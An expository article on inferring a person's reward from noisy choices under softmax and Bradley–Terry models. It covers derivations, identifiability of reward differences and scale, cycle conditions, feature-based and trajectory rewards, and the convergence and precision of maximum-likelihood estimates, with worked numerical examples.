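# Inferring a person's reward from noisy choices: when softmax models identify it, when estimates converge to it, and when they fail

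## What is estimated when a reward is inferred from choices?

Reward learning infers what people want from what they choose. A labour economist uses the job offers workers accept to infer how they trade pay against hours. An engineer records expert drivers and looks for an objective that would reproduce their driving. A company that trains a language model asks people which of two answers they prefer. In each case, the analyst observes the choices but not the objective, and infers from them a reward r(y), a number that stands for how good option y is by the person's own objective. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes how econometricians and machine-learning researchers spent decades on this problem with nearly the same probability model but quite different vocabularies.

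Someone who compares the same two answers twice may pick a different one each time, so the analyst needs a model of how reward affects choice probabilities. This inconsistency is also useful, because how often people choose the worse option gives information about how much lower its reward is. If they always chose the better option, any number of choices between A and B would show only which of the two was better.

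*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of behaviour as choices from a set of options, which may never be written down. For example, a person who demonstrates a task chooses one course of action from all those they could have performed, and a person who switches a robot off chooses that over leaving it running.

### The softmax choice rule

The usual model is the softmax choice rule. Write S for the set of options on offer. The person chooses y from S with probability

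P(y | S) = exp(β r(y)) / Σ exp(β r(z)),

where the sum runs over every option z in S. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit the best option takes all the probability. For two options a and b the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(a) − r(b)))) = σ(β(r(a) − r(b))).

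Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the two rewards are equal. The log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a to the chance of b, are β(r(a) − r(b)). This rule has several names. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the Boltzmann distribution, the multinomial logit model and the Gibbs measure, and game theorists call it logit quantal response.

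Suppose a person chooses among options A, B and C, which have rewards 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1, the exponentials of these rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the person chooses A with probability 0.665, B with 0.245 and C with 0.090. If only A and B are available, the person chooses A with probability 0.73.

| β | A, from all three | B, from all three | C, from all three | A over B, as a pair |
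|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.953 |

At β = 1 the person chooses A 2.72 times as often as B whether or not C is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, go through the proof that it holds across all menus exactly when each option has a positive strength and people choose in proportion to strength. Softmax adds that the strength is exp(β r(y)). Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, give two reasons not to use the reward itself as the strength. Rewards can be negative, and under a plain ratio rule adding a constant to every reward changes the probabilities. With rewards of 2 and 1, the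 plain ratio gives A a 67% chance against B, which drops to 52% if 10 is added to both rewards. Under softmax with β = 1, the chance is 73% in both cases.

### Two ways to derive it

One derivation starts from a person who always takes what seems best at the moment, but whose sense of what is best fluctuates. Each option has a felt value u(y) = r(y) + ε(y), where ε(y) is random noise, and the person takes the option with the highest felt value. Suppose the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, for which

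P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx)).

Write w(y) for exp(β r(y)) and W for the sum of these weights over all the options. Substituting x − r(y) for x shows that the felt value of y falls below x with probability exp(−w(y) exp(−βx)). Now fix the felt value of y at x. Option y wins if every other felt value lies below x, and because the noise terms are independent the probabilities multiply, to exp(−(W − w(y)) exp(−βx)). To get the overall chance that y wins, weight this by the density of y's felt value at x, which is β w(y) exp(−βx) exp(−w(y) exp(−βx)), and integrate over x:

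P(y | S) = ∫ β w(y) exp(−βx) exp(−W exp(−βx)) dx.

The integrand is w(y)/W times the derivative of exp(−W exp(−βx)), a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −∞ to ∞. The integral is therefore w(y)/W, which is the softmax rule.

In this derivation, a larger β means less noise. *Structural choice analysis with nested logit models* (Heiss, 2002) gives the noise variance at unit scale as π²/6, so the standard deviation is about 1.28/β. At β = 1, the standard deviation of the noise on each option is larger than the gap of 1 between A and B, and the noise puts B above A in 27% of comparisons.

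The Gumbel distribution is popular largely because it simplifies the integral, but Hamilton and colleagues report one independent motivation, from Thompson and Singh in 1967. If a sensation is the maximum of many small stimuli, its noise tends to one of three extreme-value distributions. The Gumbel is the best known of these, and all three lead to the Bradley–Terry model for pairs. If the sensation is instead the average of the stimuli, its noise tends to a normal distribution, which gives a different model. The two models usually give very similar fits in practice.

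The other derivation has no noise in it at all. The person chooses a set of probabilities p, and chooses them to maximise

Σ p(y) r(y) + (1/β) H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

The first term is expected reward. H is the entropy of the choice, which is zero when the person is certain to take one option and largest when all are equally likely. Setting the derivative with respect to p(y) to zero, with a multiplier η to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

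r(y) − (1/β)(log p(y) + 1) − η = 0.

So log p(y) equals β r(y) plus a constant that is the same for every option, and exponentiating and dividing by the total gives softmax again. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only solution. In the example at β = 1, always choosing A scores 2 with no entropy, and choosing evenly scores 1 + 1.099 = 2.099. The softmax probabilities score 1.575 + 0.832 = 2.408, the highest possible.

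*Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) offers two interpretations of the entropy bonus. Choosing precisely may take effort, so a person accepts some errors to save that effort (models in which attention takes effort can lead to the same formula). Or the person may randomise on purpose, as subjects in some experiments appear to do. Jeon and colleagues derive softmax by assuming that a person accepts an expected reward somewhat below the best. Among all choice probabilities whose expected reward falls short of the best by a given amount, softmax is the most random, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. In the example, β = 1 corresponds to a shortfall of 0.425.

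### The same choices, different meanings

Both derivations give the same probability to every option in every menu, so no amount of choice data can distinguish between them. Fudenberg and colleagues call the two observationally equivalent and credit the Gumbel result to Holman and Marley. Kang proves that the equivalence also holds when choices are made in sequence. The equivalence is peculiar to softmax. With other noise distributions and other costs of precision, the two approaches produce families of choice rules that only partly overlap.

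The same record of choices can come from passing tastes or from errors, and the difference matters when someone acts on the estimate. Goeree and colleagues note that the randomness may come from bounded rationality or from influences the analyst does not observe, and that economists more often assume the latter. If the noise is a passing taste, a person who picks C really did like C best on that occasion. With noise that averages zero, the person's average satisfaction is then 2.408 by Kang's formula for the expected maximum, and a helper who always supplied A would reduce it to 2. If the noise is error, the person's average satisfaction is only 1.575, and the same helper would raise it to 2.

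A good fit also does not show that either account is right. McFadden (1976) warned in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that analysts can use, or misuse, the logit formula without any theory of choice.

### How the rule reached reward learning

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people compare two stimuli by comparing two sensations with normally distributed noise. At about the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed what is now called the Bradley–Terry model to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959, Duncan Luce derived the version for any number of options from his choice axiom, the condition on ratios described above.

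Economists used the rule to measure preferences. Daniel McFadden set out the method in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). He recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. He extended their work by making the reward a function of observable attributes such as cost. Heiss applies the method to 210 people travelling between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne by car, train, bus or plane. In one of his models, an extra hour on the ground lowers a mode's reward by 0.6 units, which cuts the odds of choosing it by about 45%. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) applied the rule to games in which each player responds noisily to opponents who do the same, and fitted the resulting model to laboratory data by maximum likelihood.

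The rule entered artificial intelligence through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), several groups with different motivations arrived at it within a short time. One of these groups was Brian Ziebart and colleagues, whose 2008 maximum-entropy method picks the most random distribution over behaviour that still matches certain features of the demonstrations. Researchers then applied the rule to comparisons between two courses of action, and later to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, and train this reward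 model to predict the annotators' choices under Bradley–Terry. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes Boltzmann-rational choice as the standard assumption, with β held fixed across all the data.

### Fitting the reward to data

Suppose the data consist of n choices, and that on occasion t the person chose y_t from the set S_t. The log-likelihood of a candidate reward r is the logarithm of the probability that r gives to the whole record:

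L(r) = Σ [β r(y_t) − log Σ exp(β r(z))],

where the outer sum runs over the n occasions and the inner one over the options z in S_t. For comparisons each term becomes log σ(β(r(winner) − r(loser))). Maximum likelihood selects the reward for which L(r) is highest, that is, the reward under which the observed choices were least surprising.

Suppose A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons. Fix β at 1 and let d be the difference r(A) − r(B). The log-likelihood is then 73 log σ(d) + 27 log σ(−d). Its slope, 73 − 100σ(d), is zero when σ(d) = 0.73, so the estimate is d = log(73/27) = 0.99. The log-likelihood is −58.3 there, compared with −69.3 at d = 0 and −85.9 at d = 3. At the estimate, the model predicts 73 wins for A, the same number as observed. With more options, the maximum-likelihood estimate under Bradley–Terry likewise matches every option's predicted number of wins to its observed number.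 The log-likelihood is also concave in the rewards, so a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. A neural-network reward model is trained to maximise the same expression over the network's parameters, where that guarantee no longer holds.

### Identifiable, consistent, misspecified

Three properties decide whether the number that comes out of this procedure deserves trust.

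A quantity is identifiable if the probabilities of all observable outcomes determine it uniquely. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) define a model as identifiable if two different sets of rewards never produce the same distribution of outcomes. Under Bradley–Terry with β known, the difference between the rewards of A and B is identifiable because it equals the log odds of choosing A over B, divided by β. The overall level of the rewards is not identifiable, because rewards of 102, 101 and 100 produce the same choice probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. If a quantity is not identifiable, no estimation method can recover it, even from unlimited choices of the same kind.

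An estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the true value as the data grow. In the example, the logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's wins is a consistent estimator of the difference. It converges to 1, with a standard error of about 0.23 after 100 comparisons and 0.023 after 10,000. Consistency is a property of the estimator, so an identifiable quantity can have an inconsistent estimator, such as one that uses only the first hundred comparisons. But an unidentifiable quantity has no consistent estimator, because the data would look the same under two different true values.

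A model is misspecified if no values of its parameters reproduce the true choice probabilities. Fang and colleagues use rock, paper, scissors as their example. Similarly, people might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. The log odds around this loop add up to 2.54, but under Bradley–Terry they must add up to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. Maximum likelihood still produces estimates. If the analyst collects equally many comparisons of each pair, the three estimated rewards converge to the same number, and the fitted model predicts an even split in comparisons that really go 70 to 30.

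## What would unlimited choice data reveal about the reward?

Suppose the softmax rule holds exactly, and a person has chosen so many times from every menu that the analyst knows each choice probability. The analyst then knows the left side of the log-odds equation for every pair of options:

log [P(a over b) / P(b over a)] = β(r(a) − r(b)).

The log odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer, so the analyst can learn nothing more about r and β from larger menus than from the log odds for pairs.

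### Differences in unknown units

If β is known, unlimited choice data determine the rewards except for a constant added to all of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that two rewards produce the same softmax probabilities over a finite set only if they differ by a constant. To see why, suppose r and r′ give every option y the same probability. Dividing one softmax formula by the other shows that exp(β(r′(y) − r(y))) equals the ratio of the two normalising sums. That ratio does not depend on y, so neither does r′(y) − r(y).

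If β is unknown, even unlimited choice data can't determine the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C with β = 1, rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with β = 0.5, and rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 with β = 2 all give A a 73% chance of being chosen over B and an 88% chance over C. The data therefore can't distinguish someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from someone who cares less but chooses more carefully.

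Ratios of differences do not depend on the units. In all three cases, the gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B. The ranking is also the same, but only because β is positive in each. With β = −1 and rewards of −2, −1 and 0, the probabilities are still the same, but the person tends to pick whatever is worse for them.

Travel data show the same thing. Heiss fitted two models to the same 210 travellers. In the first, an hour on the ground lowers a mode's reward by 0.60 and an hour in the air lowers it by 3.35. In the second, which allows the noise on similar modes to be correlated, the figures are 1.30 and 7.18. They are about twice as large because the two models measure reward in different units. The ratio of air to ground barely changes, from 5.6 to 5.5.

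### Known payoffs or known β

Laboratory studies of games use the same equation as reward learning but estimate a different unknown. In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so r is known and researchers estimate β, as McKelvey and Palfrey did when they fitted quantal response to records of play. Researchers in reward learning usually fix β, often at 1, and estimate r.

Suppose a laboratory pays a subject $2 for choosing option A and $1 for choosing option B, and the subject chooses A 73% of the time. The log odds are 1 and the payoffs differ by a dollar, so the experimenter reports β = 1 per dollar. A reward learner who sees the same choices but not the payoffs sets β to 1 and reports a reward difference of 1, in no particular unit. The experimenter is assuming that reward equals money. If the second dollar is worth only half as much to the subject as the first, and reward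 is measured in first dollars, the true reward difference is 0.5 and the true β is 2.

An analyst who knows neither quantity needs a normalisation. Econometricians usually fix the variance of the noise, which amounts to setting β = 1. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead infer how much weight a user puts on each of several quality scores, and require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. If the choices fix β times the weights at 3 and 1, then β must be 4 and the weights 0.75 and 0.25. The value of β therefore depends on the convention. The choice of convention does not affect how options are ranked, but it can matter when a developer trains a policy that trades the reward off against something else.

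Other measurements can fix the scale without a convention. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the reward of each response as normally distributed, with its own mean and standard deviation. Comparisons alone cannot identify both, but the paper proves that they become identifiable if the analyst also knows the probabilities that a response's reward exceeds two fixed thresholds. For example, if the reward exceeds 0 with probability 0.84 and 1 with probability 0.5, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1.

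### Options that nobody compares

So far we have assumed that the log odds are known for every pair of options, but in practice people compare only some pairs. A comparison graph has a point for each option and a line between any two that people have compared. If a path of lines joins two options, adding the log odds along the path gives β times the difference in their rewards, even if nobody compared them directly. If no path joins them, the difference could be anything.

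Suppose A, B and C are answers to one prompt, D and E are answers to another, and people only compare answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the rewards of both D and E changes no choice probability. The data determine three independent reward differences here, and n − k in general for n options in k separate groups. Knowing the probability of a single choice between the groups, such as C over D, would also determine how the rewards in one group compare with those in the other.

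Data for training language models usually have this structure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a different constant to the reward for each prompt leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. A reward model trained on such data might score a poem at 3.2 and a program at 1.1, but the comparisons do not support the conclusion that the poem is better.

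The unknown constant cancels when someone uses the scores to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, or to compare two language models by their average scores on the same prompts. But it can affect which answers are kept when someone filters answers to different prompts by a fixed threshold, such as a score above 2.

The units of reward may also differ between prompts. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a model in which people's choices are noisier on some prompts than on others. Multiplying the rewards and the noise for one prompt by the same factor does not change the choice probabilities, so a reward gap of 1 on one prompt need not mean the same as a gap of 1 on another.

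### The cycle condition

Suppose the analyst has a list of log odds but doesn't assume that the softmax rule produced them. Let ℓ(a, b) be the log odds of a over b, so that ℓ(b, a) = −ℓ(a, b), and let β = 1, since the scale is arbitrary. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a complete test of whether any reward could have produced the list under softmax. If the comparison graph is connected and no probability is 0 or 1, a single reward per option exists if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle. The reward is then unique up to an additive constant.

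If ℓ(a, b) = r(a) − r(b) for every compared pair, the rewards cancel when ℓ is summed around any cycle, so the sum is zero. This is one half of the proof, and it is the same argument that ruled out a reward for the 70% loop of A, B and C.

For the other half, suppose every cycle sums to zero. Give one reference option a reward of 0. For any other option i, follow a path of comparisons from i to the reference option, and let r(i) be the sum of the log odds along it. This sum is the same for every path, because going out along one path and back along another makes a closed loop, which splits into simple cycles that sum to zero and retraced steps that cancel. For any compared pair a and b, one path from a to the reference option steps first to b and then follows b's path, so r(a) = ℓ(a, b) + r(b). The log odds of a over b therefore equal r(a) − r(b), as required. Any other reward that fits has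 the same difference across every line of a connected graph, so it can differ only by a constant.

If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of choosing A over B is 0.731, as is that of choosing B over C, and the probability of choosing A over C is 0.881. The log odds are 1, 1 and 2. Adding them around the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so these probabilities pass the test.

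A consistent ranking is not enough for a softmax reward to exist. Suppose the person now chooses A over C only 73.1% of the time. The majority choices still rank A above B and B above C, but the sum is now 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no rewards fit. If A is one unit above B and B is one unit above C, then A must be two units above C, and the person would have to choose A over C 88.1% of the time.

When people have compared every pair, checking the triangles is enough to check every cycle, because any longer cycle breaks up into triangles. If people have compared only A with B and B with C, there is no cycle, and some reward will fit any two log odds. Testing the softmax rule on comparisons therefore requires comparing more pairs than are needed to connect the graph. Xing ran such a test on human votes between chatbots and found cyclic patterns too large for sampling error to explain.

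Choices can pass the test even when the fitted reward differs from what the person values. Xing points out that a bias in favour of some options can pass if it works like a bonus attached to each option. Suppose C is written in a familiar format that adds 1.5 to its apparent reward. The log odds become 1 for A over B, −0.5 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. They still sum to zero around the cycle, but the fitted reward places C above B although the person values B more.

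The fitted reward need not come from anyone's preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a Bradley–Terry reward exists exactly when each option can be assigned a positive number h so that the odds of a being preferred to b are h(a)/h(b). The reward is then log h. They also show that this happens whenever the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two sources, such as a strong model for "good" answers and a weak model for "bad" ones. Suppose the strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the weak one with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. When A and B appear together, A is the preferred answer three times as often as B, and the same calculation for the other pairs gives rewards of 1.10, 0 and −1.61. Bradley–Terry fits perfectly, and the reward measures how much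 more often the strong model writes an answer than the weak one does.

Adding up scores around a cycle of comparisons can also help to fix the scale. Khorasani and colleagues study a model in which each comparison has a known margin m in reward units, based on how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. The model's score for the comparison is (r(a) − r(b) − m)/q, where q is the unknown noise scale and corresponds to 1/β. Around a cycle the rewards cancel, leaving only the margins divided by q, so the scores determine q if the margins around some cycle do not sum to zero. With margins of 1 for A over B, B over C and A over C, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the scale is identifiable. With margins of 1, 1 and 2, the sum is 0 and the scale is not identifiable, because the margins could themselves be differences in reward. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the result concerns the model's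 scores, which annotators do not supply directly, and that most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses.

### Rewards built from features

Analysts often assume that reward is a weighted sum of features, r(y) = w₁x₁(y) + … + w_L x_L(y). The log odds of choosing a over b are then β times the weighted sum of the differences between their features. Two sets of weights give the same probabilities if the difference between them is at right angles to every feature difference in the data. Shen and colleagues note that if the feature differences span the whole space, no two different sets of weights can meet this condition, so the choices determine β times every weight.

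No amount of data can determine the weight of a feature that is the same for every option in each comparison. A traveller's income, for example, is the same whether they take the train or the plane. If income raised the reward of every mode equally, their choices would not change. Heiss therefore estimates the effect of income on each mode relative to flying. In one of his models, an extra $10,000 of household income lowers the reward of the car by 0.20, the bus by 0.46 and the train by 0.68, compared with the plane. The model would fit equally well with 1 added to all four effects, including the plane's effect of zero.

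The unknown constants for separate prompts are another case of the same problem. If the weights are the same for poems and code, the analyst can learn about both from comparisons within each group, even though no one compares a poem with a program. But a feature that is 1 for poems and 0 for code never differs between two poems or two programs, so the analyst can't learn its weight or the difference in reward level between the groups.

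Features can also vary without spanning the space. Suppose that in every comparison the answer with one more fact is also ten words longer. The choices then fix only w₁ + 10w₂, where w₁ is the weight on facts and w₂ the weight on words. If that sum is 1, the person may value facts at 1 and words at 0, facts at 0 and words at 0.1, or even facts at −1 and words at 0.2. All three pairs of weights predict the same choices in the data, but they assign different rewards to a long answer with no facts.

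Repeating a comparison makes the estimate of its choice probability more precise, but it doesn't constrain the reward weights in any new direction. In one task, Shen and colleagues infer a user's weights on 29 scores for summaries of radiology reports. The weights add up to 1, so they can vary in only 28 independent directions, and ten comparisons can inform at most ten of them. Estimates in the other directions depend on the method's prior assumptions.

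### Comparing whole trajectories

In a task with several steps, people may compare whole trajectories, such as two video clips of a robot. Analysts usually assume that people judge a trajectory by its return, the discounted sum of its rewards G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the states it passes through. The softmax rule then gives log odds of β(G − G′) for choosing a trajectory with return G over one with return G′. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result of Skalse and colleagues that, if β is known, these comparisons determine the return of every possible trajectory up to one additive constant. The argument is the same as for single options, with each trajectory treated as an option. The log odds of choosing a trajectory over a fixed reference trajectory, divided by β, give its return relative to the reference.

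This is enough to find an optimal policy, because adding the same constant to every return does not change which policy has the highest expected return. Lang and colleagues conclude that softmax comparisons determine the optimal policy if people see everything that happens.

The reward at each step is less certain. Suppose every trajectory reaches the same checkpoint after one step. Subtracting 1 from the first step's reward and adding 1/γ to the second's leaves every return unchanged, so the comparisons cannot show when the reward arrived. This is an example of potential shaping, a family of reward changes that leave behaviour the same.

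Comparing fragments of trajectories can remove this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare every possible fragment, including a single step against an empty fragment, their choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. An empty fragment has a return of zero by definition, which provides the zero point that ordinary comparisons lack. The reward of a single step is then the log odds of choosing it over the empty fragment, divided by β. It is less clear how an annotator would compare a moment of robot movement with an empty clip.

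### Why perfect choices hide magnitudes

A more careful person's choices make it easier to learn which option is better, but not how much better it is. The analyst learns the size of the difference from how often the person picks the worse option, which a careful person rarely does. The table gives the expected number of such choices per million comparisons.

| β | B over A (gap of 1) | C over A (gap of 2) |
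|---|---|---|
| 1 | 268,941 | 119,203 |
| 3 | 47,426 | 2,473 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.002 |
| without limit | 0 | 0 |

At any finite β, an analyst who knew both probabilities exactly could take the log odds and see that the second gap is twice the first. At β = 10, learning this from observed choices would take hundreds of millions of comparisons. In the limit of infinite β, both probabilities are zero, and rewards of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same choices as rewards of 100, 1 and 0, so the analyst can recover only the ranking. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy softmax comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones do.

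Noiseless choices can reveal more than the order of rewards when the options themselves combine rewards. Suppose a perfectly consistent person chooses between B for certain and a gamble between A and C. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the person is indifferent when the gamble gives A a 50% chance. If the rewards are 100, 1 and 0, they are indifferent when it gives A a 1% chance. The probability at which they are indifferent therefore shows where B's reward lies between those of A and C. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences over lotteries of trajectories likewise determine returns up to an additive constant and a positive scale. They also show that noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments can sometimes fix the ratios of rewards, for instance when one large reward exactly equals two smaller ones in sequence. But if people only choose among A, B and C themselves, magnitudes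 can be inferred only from the noise.

Language-model datasets contain little direct evidence of this noise, because people often judge each pair of answers only once. If answer A beats answer B in a single comparison and nothing else limits their scores, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the scores grows, so no finite gap is the best estimate. *ResponseRank* attributes the finite gaps that reward models learn in practice partly to the smoothness of neural networks, which give similar scores to similar answers. The model in effect estimates a choice probability from many similar pairs, so the size of the gap depends on which pairs the network treats as similar.

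## When does maximum likelihood find the true reward?

An analyst could determine reward differences from unlimited choices, but has only a finite record of them. Suppose the softmax rule is exactly right and the analyst uses maximum likelihood to estimate the rewards of a fixed set of options. The estimates converge to the true rewards if a few conditions hold.

The model must include everything that affects the choices. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, simulated contests in which one side had an advantage, such as playing at home, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model that omitted the advantage. The error in the estimated strengths did not shrink as more competitors joined, even though each one added more results. The usual theory also assumes answers are independent. If annotators copy each other, a thousand answers may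 carry no more information than a hundred.

The analyst must also normalise the reward, for example by fixing β and setting C's reward to zero, so that the estimate is unique and can converge.

People must also keep making every comparison that the answer depends on. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) note in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that, for a fixed set of options, it is enough for the comparison graph to be connected and for the number of comparisons on each of its lines to grow without limit. Suppose people compare A with B indefinitely but stop comparing B with C after 50 answers, and never compare A with C. The estimated gap between A and C then keeps a standard error of about 0.32, however many times people compare A with B.

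Finally, the true reward differences must be finite, because perfectly consistent choices reveal only the ranking. Li and Xu (2026) prove a related result in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*. For any fixed number of answers, the worst-case error of every estimation method is unbounded if the true log odds may be arbitrarily large. A thousand comparisons at log odds of 20 will almost certainly look the same as a thousand at log odds of 40, because the better option will win all of them.

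### Why the estimate converges

Take one pair, A and B, with β = 1 and a true gap of Δ = 1, so that A wins with probability p = 0.731. Let d be a candidate value for the gap. As the comparisons accumulate, the share that A wins approaches p, and the average log-likelihood per comparison approaches

ℓ(d) = p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The slope of this function is p − σ(d), which falls as d rises. The function is therefore concave, and its only peak is at the true gap, where σ(d) = p.

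With enough data, the peak of the average log-likelihood is close to the peak of ℓ. The value of ℓ is −0.582 at the true gap, d = 1, −0.609 at d = 0.5, and −0.605 at d = 1.5. With enough data, the average log-likelihood at each of these three points is close to its limit, so it is higher at 1 than at 0.5 or 1.5. Because it is concave, its peak must then lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The same argument works for any interval around the true gap, however narrow, so the estimate converges to the true gap.

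With more options, the analyst replaces the interval with a small region around the true rewards. Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected loss is a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences between the true and fitted choice probabilities, where each pair's weight depends on how often people compare it. A divergence is zero only when the two probabilities agree, so if some reward matches the true probabilities for every compared pair, the best-fitting reward must match them too. If the compared pairs connect all the options, these probabilities determine the reward differences. Pairs that people never compare have no weight, so errors in predicting them do not themselves add to the loss.

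### Fitted wins equal observed wins

At the maximum, a small change to any option's reward leaves the log-likelihood unchanged to first order. Let w(a, b) be the number of times a beat b, n(a, b) the number of times people compared them, and p̂(a, b) the fitted probability that a wins. Raising r(a) changes the log-likelihood at a rate of β(1 − p̂(a, b)) for each win over b and −βp̂(a, b) for each loss. Adding these up gives the score equation for option a:

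β Σ [w(a, b) − n(a, b) p̂(a, b)] = 0,

where the sum runs over a's opponents b. The model therefore predicts exactly as many wins for each option as it actually had.

Suppose people compare each pair of A, B and C 100 times. A beats B 73 times, B beats C 73 times and A beats C 88 times, so the three options have 161, 100 and 39 wins. The estimated reward gap is 0.995 between A and B, and the same between B and C. If the counts had been 80, 80 and 81 instead, the win totals would be the same and so would the estimates, although the model would fit the record less well. Once the analyst knows how often people compared each pair, the win totals contain all the information about the rewards, and the rest of the record is useful for testing the model.

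Elo chess ratings use the same difference between observed and predicted wins. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the actual result minus the expected one. Fang and colleagues explain that this update amounts to a small step up the slope of the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each weight has its own score equation. The equation requires the total of the corresponding feature among the chosen options to equal its expected total under the model. For example, if the preferred answers contain 500 facts, the expected number under the fitted model must also be 500.

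### The information in one comparison

The score also shows how precise an estimate will be. At the true gap Δ, a single comparison changes the slope of the log-likelihood by β(1 − p) if A wins and by −βp if B wins. The average of these changes is zero, and their variance is

I = β² p(1 − p).

This is the Fisher information about Δ in one comparison. After n independent comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is approximately 1/√(nI).

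With β = 1 and 1,000 comparisons between two options, the estimated reward gap has a standard error of 0.07 if the true gap is 1 and 0.64 if it is 6. The error is larger for a gap of 6 because the person chooses the worse option only about 2.5 times in 1,000 on average. If they choose it once, the estimated gap is 6.9, and if they choose it five times, the estimate is 5.3. There is an 8% chance that they never choose it.

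The next table keeps the gap at 1 and varies β, which the analyst is assumed to know.

| β | Chance that A beats B | Standard error after 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.07 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.11 |

Choices carry little information when β is low, because they are nearly random, or when β is high, because the person almost never picks B. The information per comparison is β²p(1 − p). Setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives βΔ tanh(βΔ/2) = 2, so the information is greatest at βΔ ≈ 2.4, where the person picks the better option about 92% of the time. At β = 10 the formula gives a standard error of 0.47, but this means little, because the person picks A in all 1,000 comparisons in 96% of samples.

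An analyst who can't change β but can add intermediate options can use the same number to space them. With equal steps and equal numbers of comparisons, the standard error for the whole gap is lowest when each step is about 2.4/β. Suppose two options are 6 apart at β = 1, and two others divide the gap into three steps of 2. Spreading the 1,000 comparisons evenly over the steps gives a standard error of 0.29 for the whole gap, compared with 0.64 from comparing the two ends directly.

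### When no finite estimate exists

Suppose A beats B in all 20 comparisons. The likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so there is no finite estimate, just as when people judge a pair only once. This can happen even if the model is right and the true gap is moderate. A gap of 3 produces this result in 38% of samples. Any gap below 1.8 would produce it less than 5% of the time, so the data are evidence against small gaps, but they set no upper limit.

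In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford showed that a finite, unique estimate exists if and only if a chain of wins leads from every option to every other, with each option in the chain having beaten the next. Fang and colleagues give an equivalent condition: however one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other. The condition fails if any option is undefeated, but it can also fail when every option has both won and lost. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have each beaten the other, and A and B have won every comparison with C and D. Raising the rewards of A and B together, relative to those of C and D, then always increases the likelihood, so no finite estimate maximizes it.

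Rewards built from features have the same problem, which statisticians call separation. It occurs when some set of weights scores every chosen option at least as high as the rejected one, and at least one chosen option strictly higher. Adding ever larger multiples of those weights to any candidate estimate keeps raising the likelihood. Li and Xu stress that the answers can be separated even when the questions are informative about every weight, because Fisher information averages over possible answers, while separation depends on the answers people actually gave.

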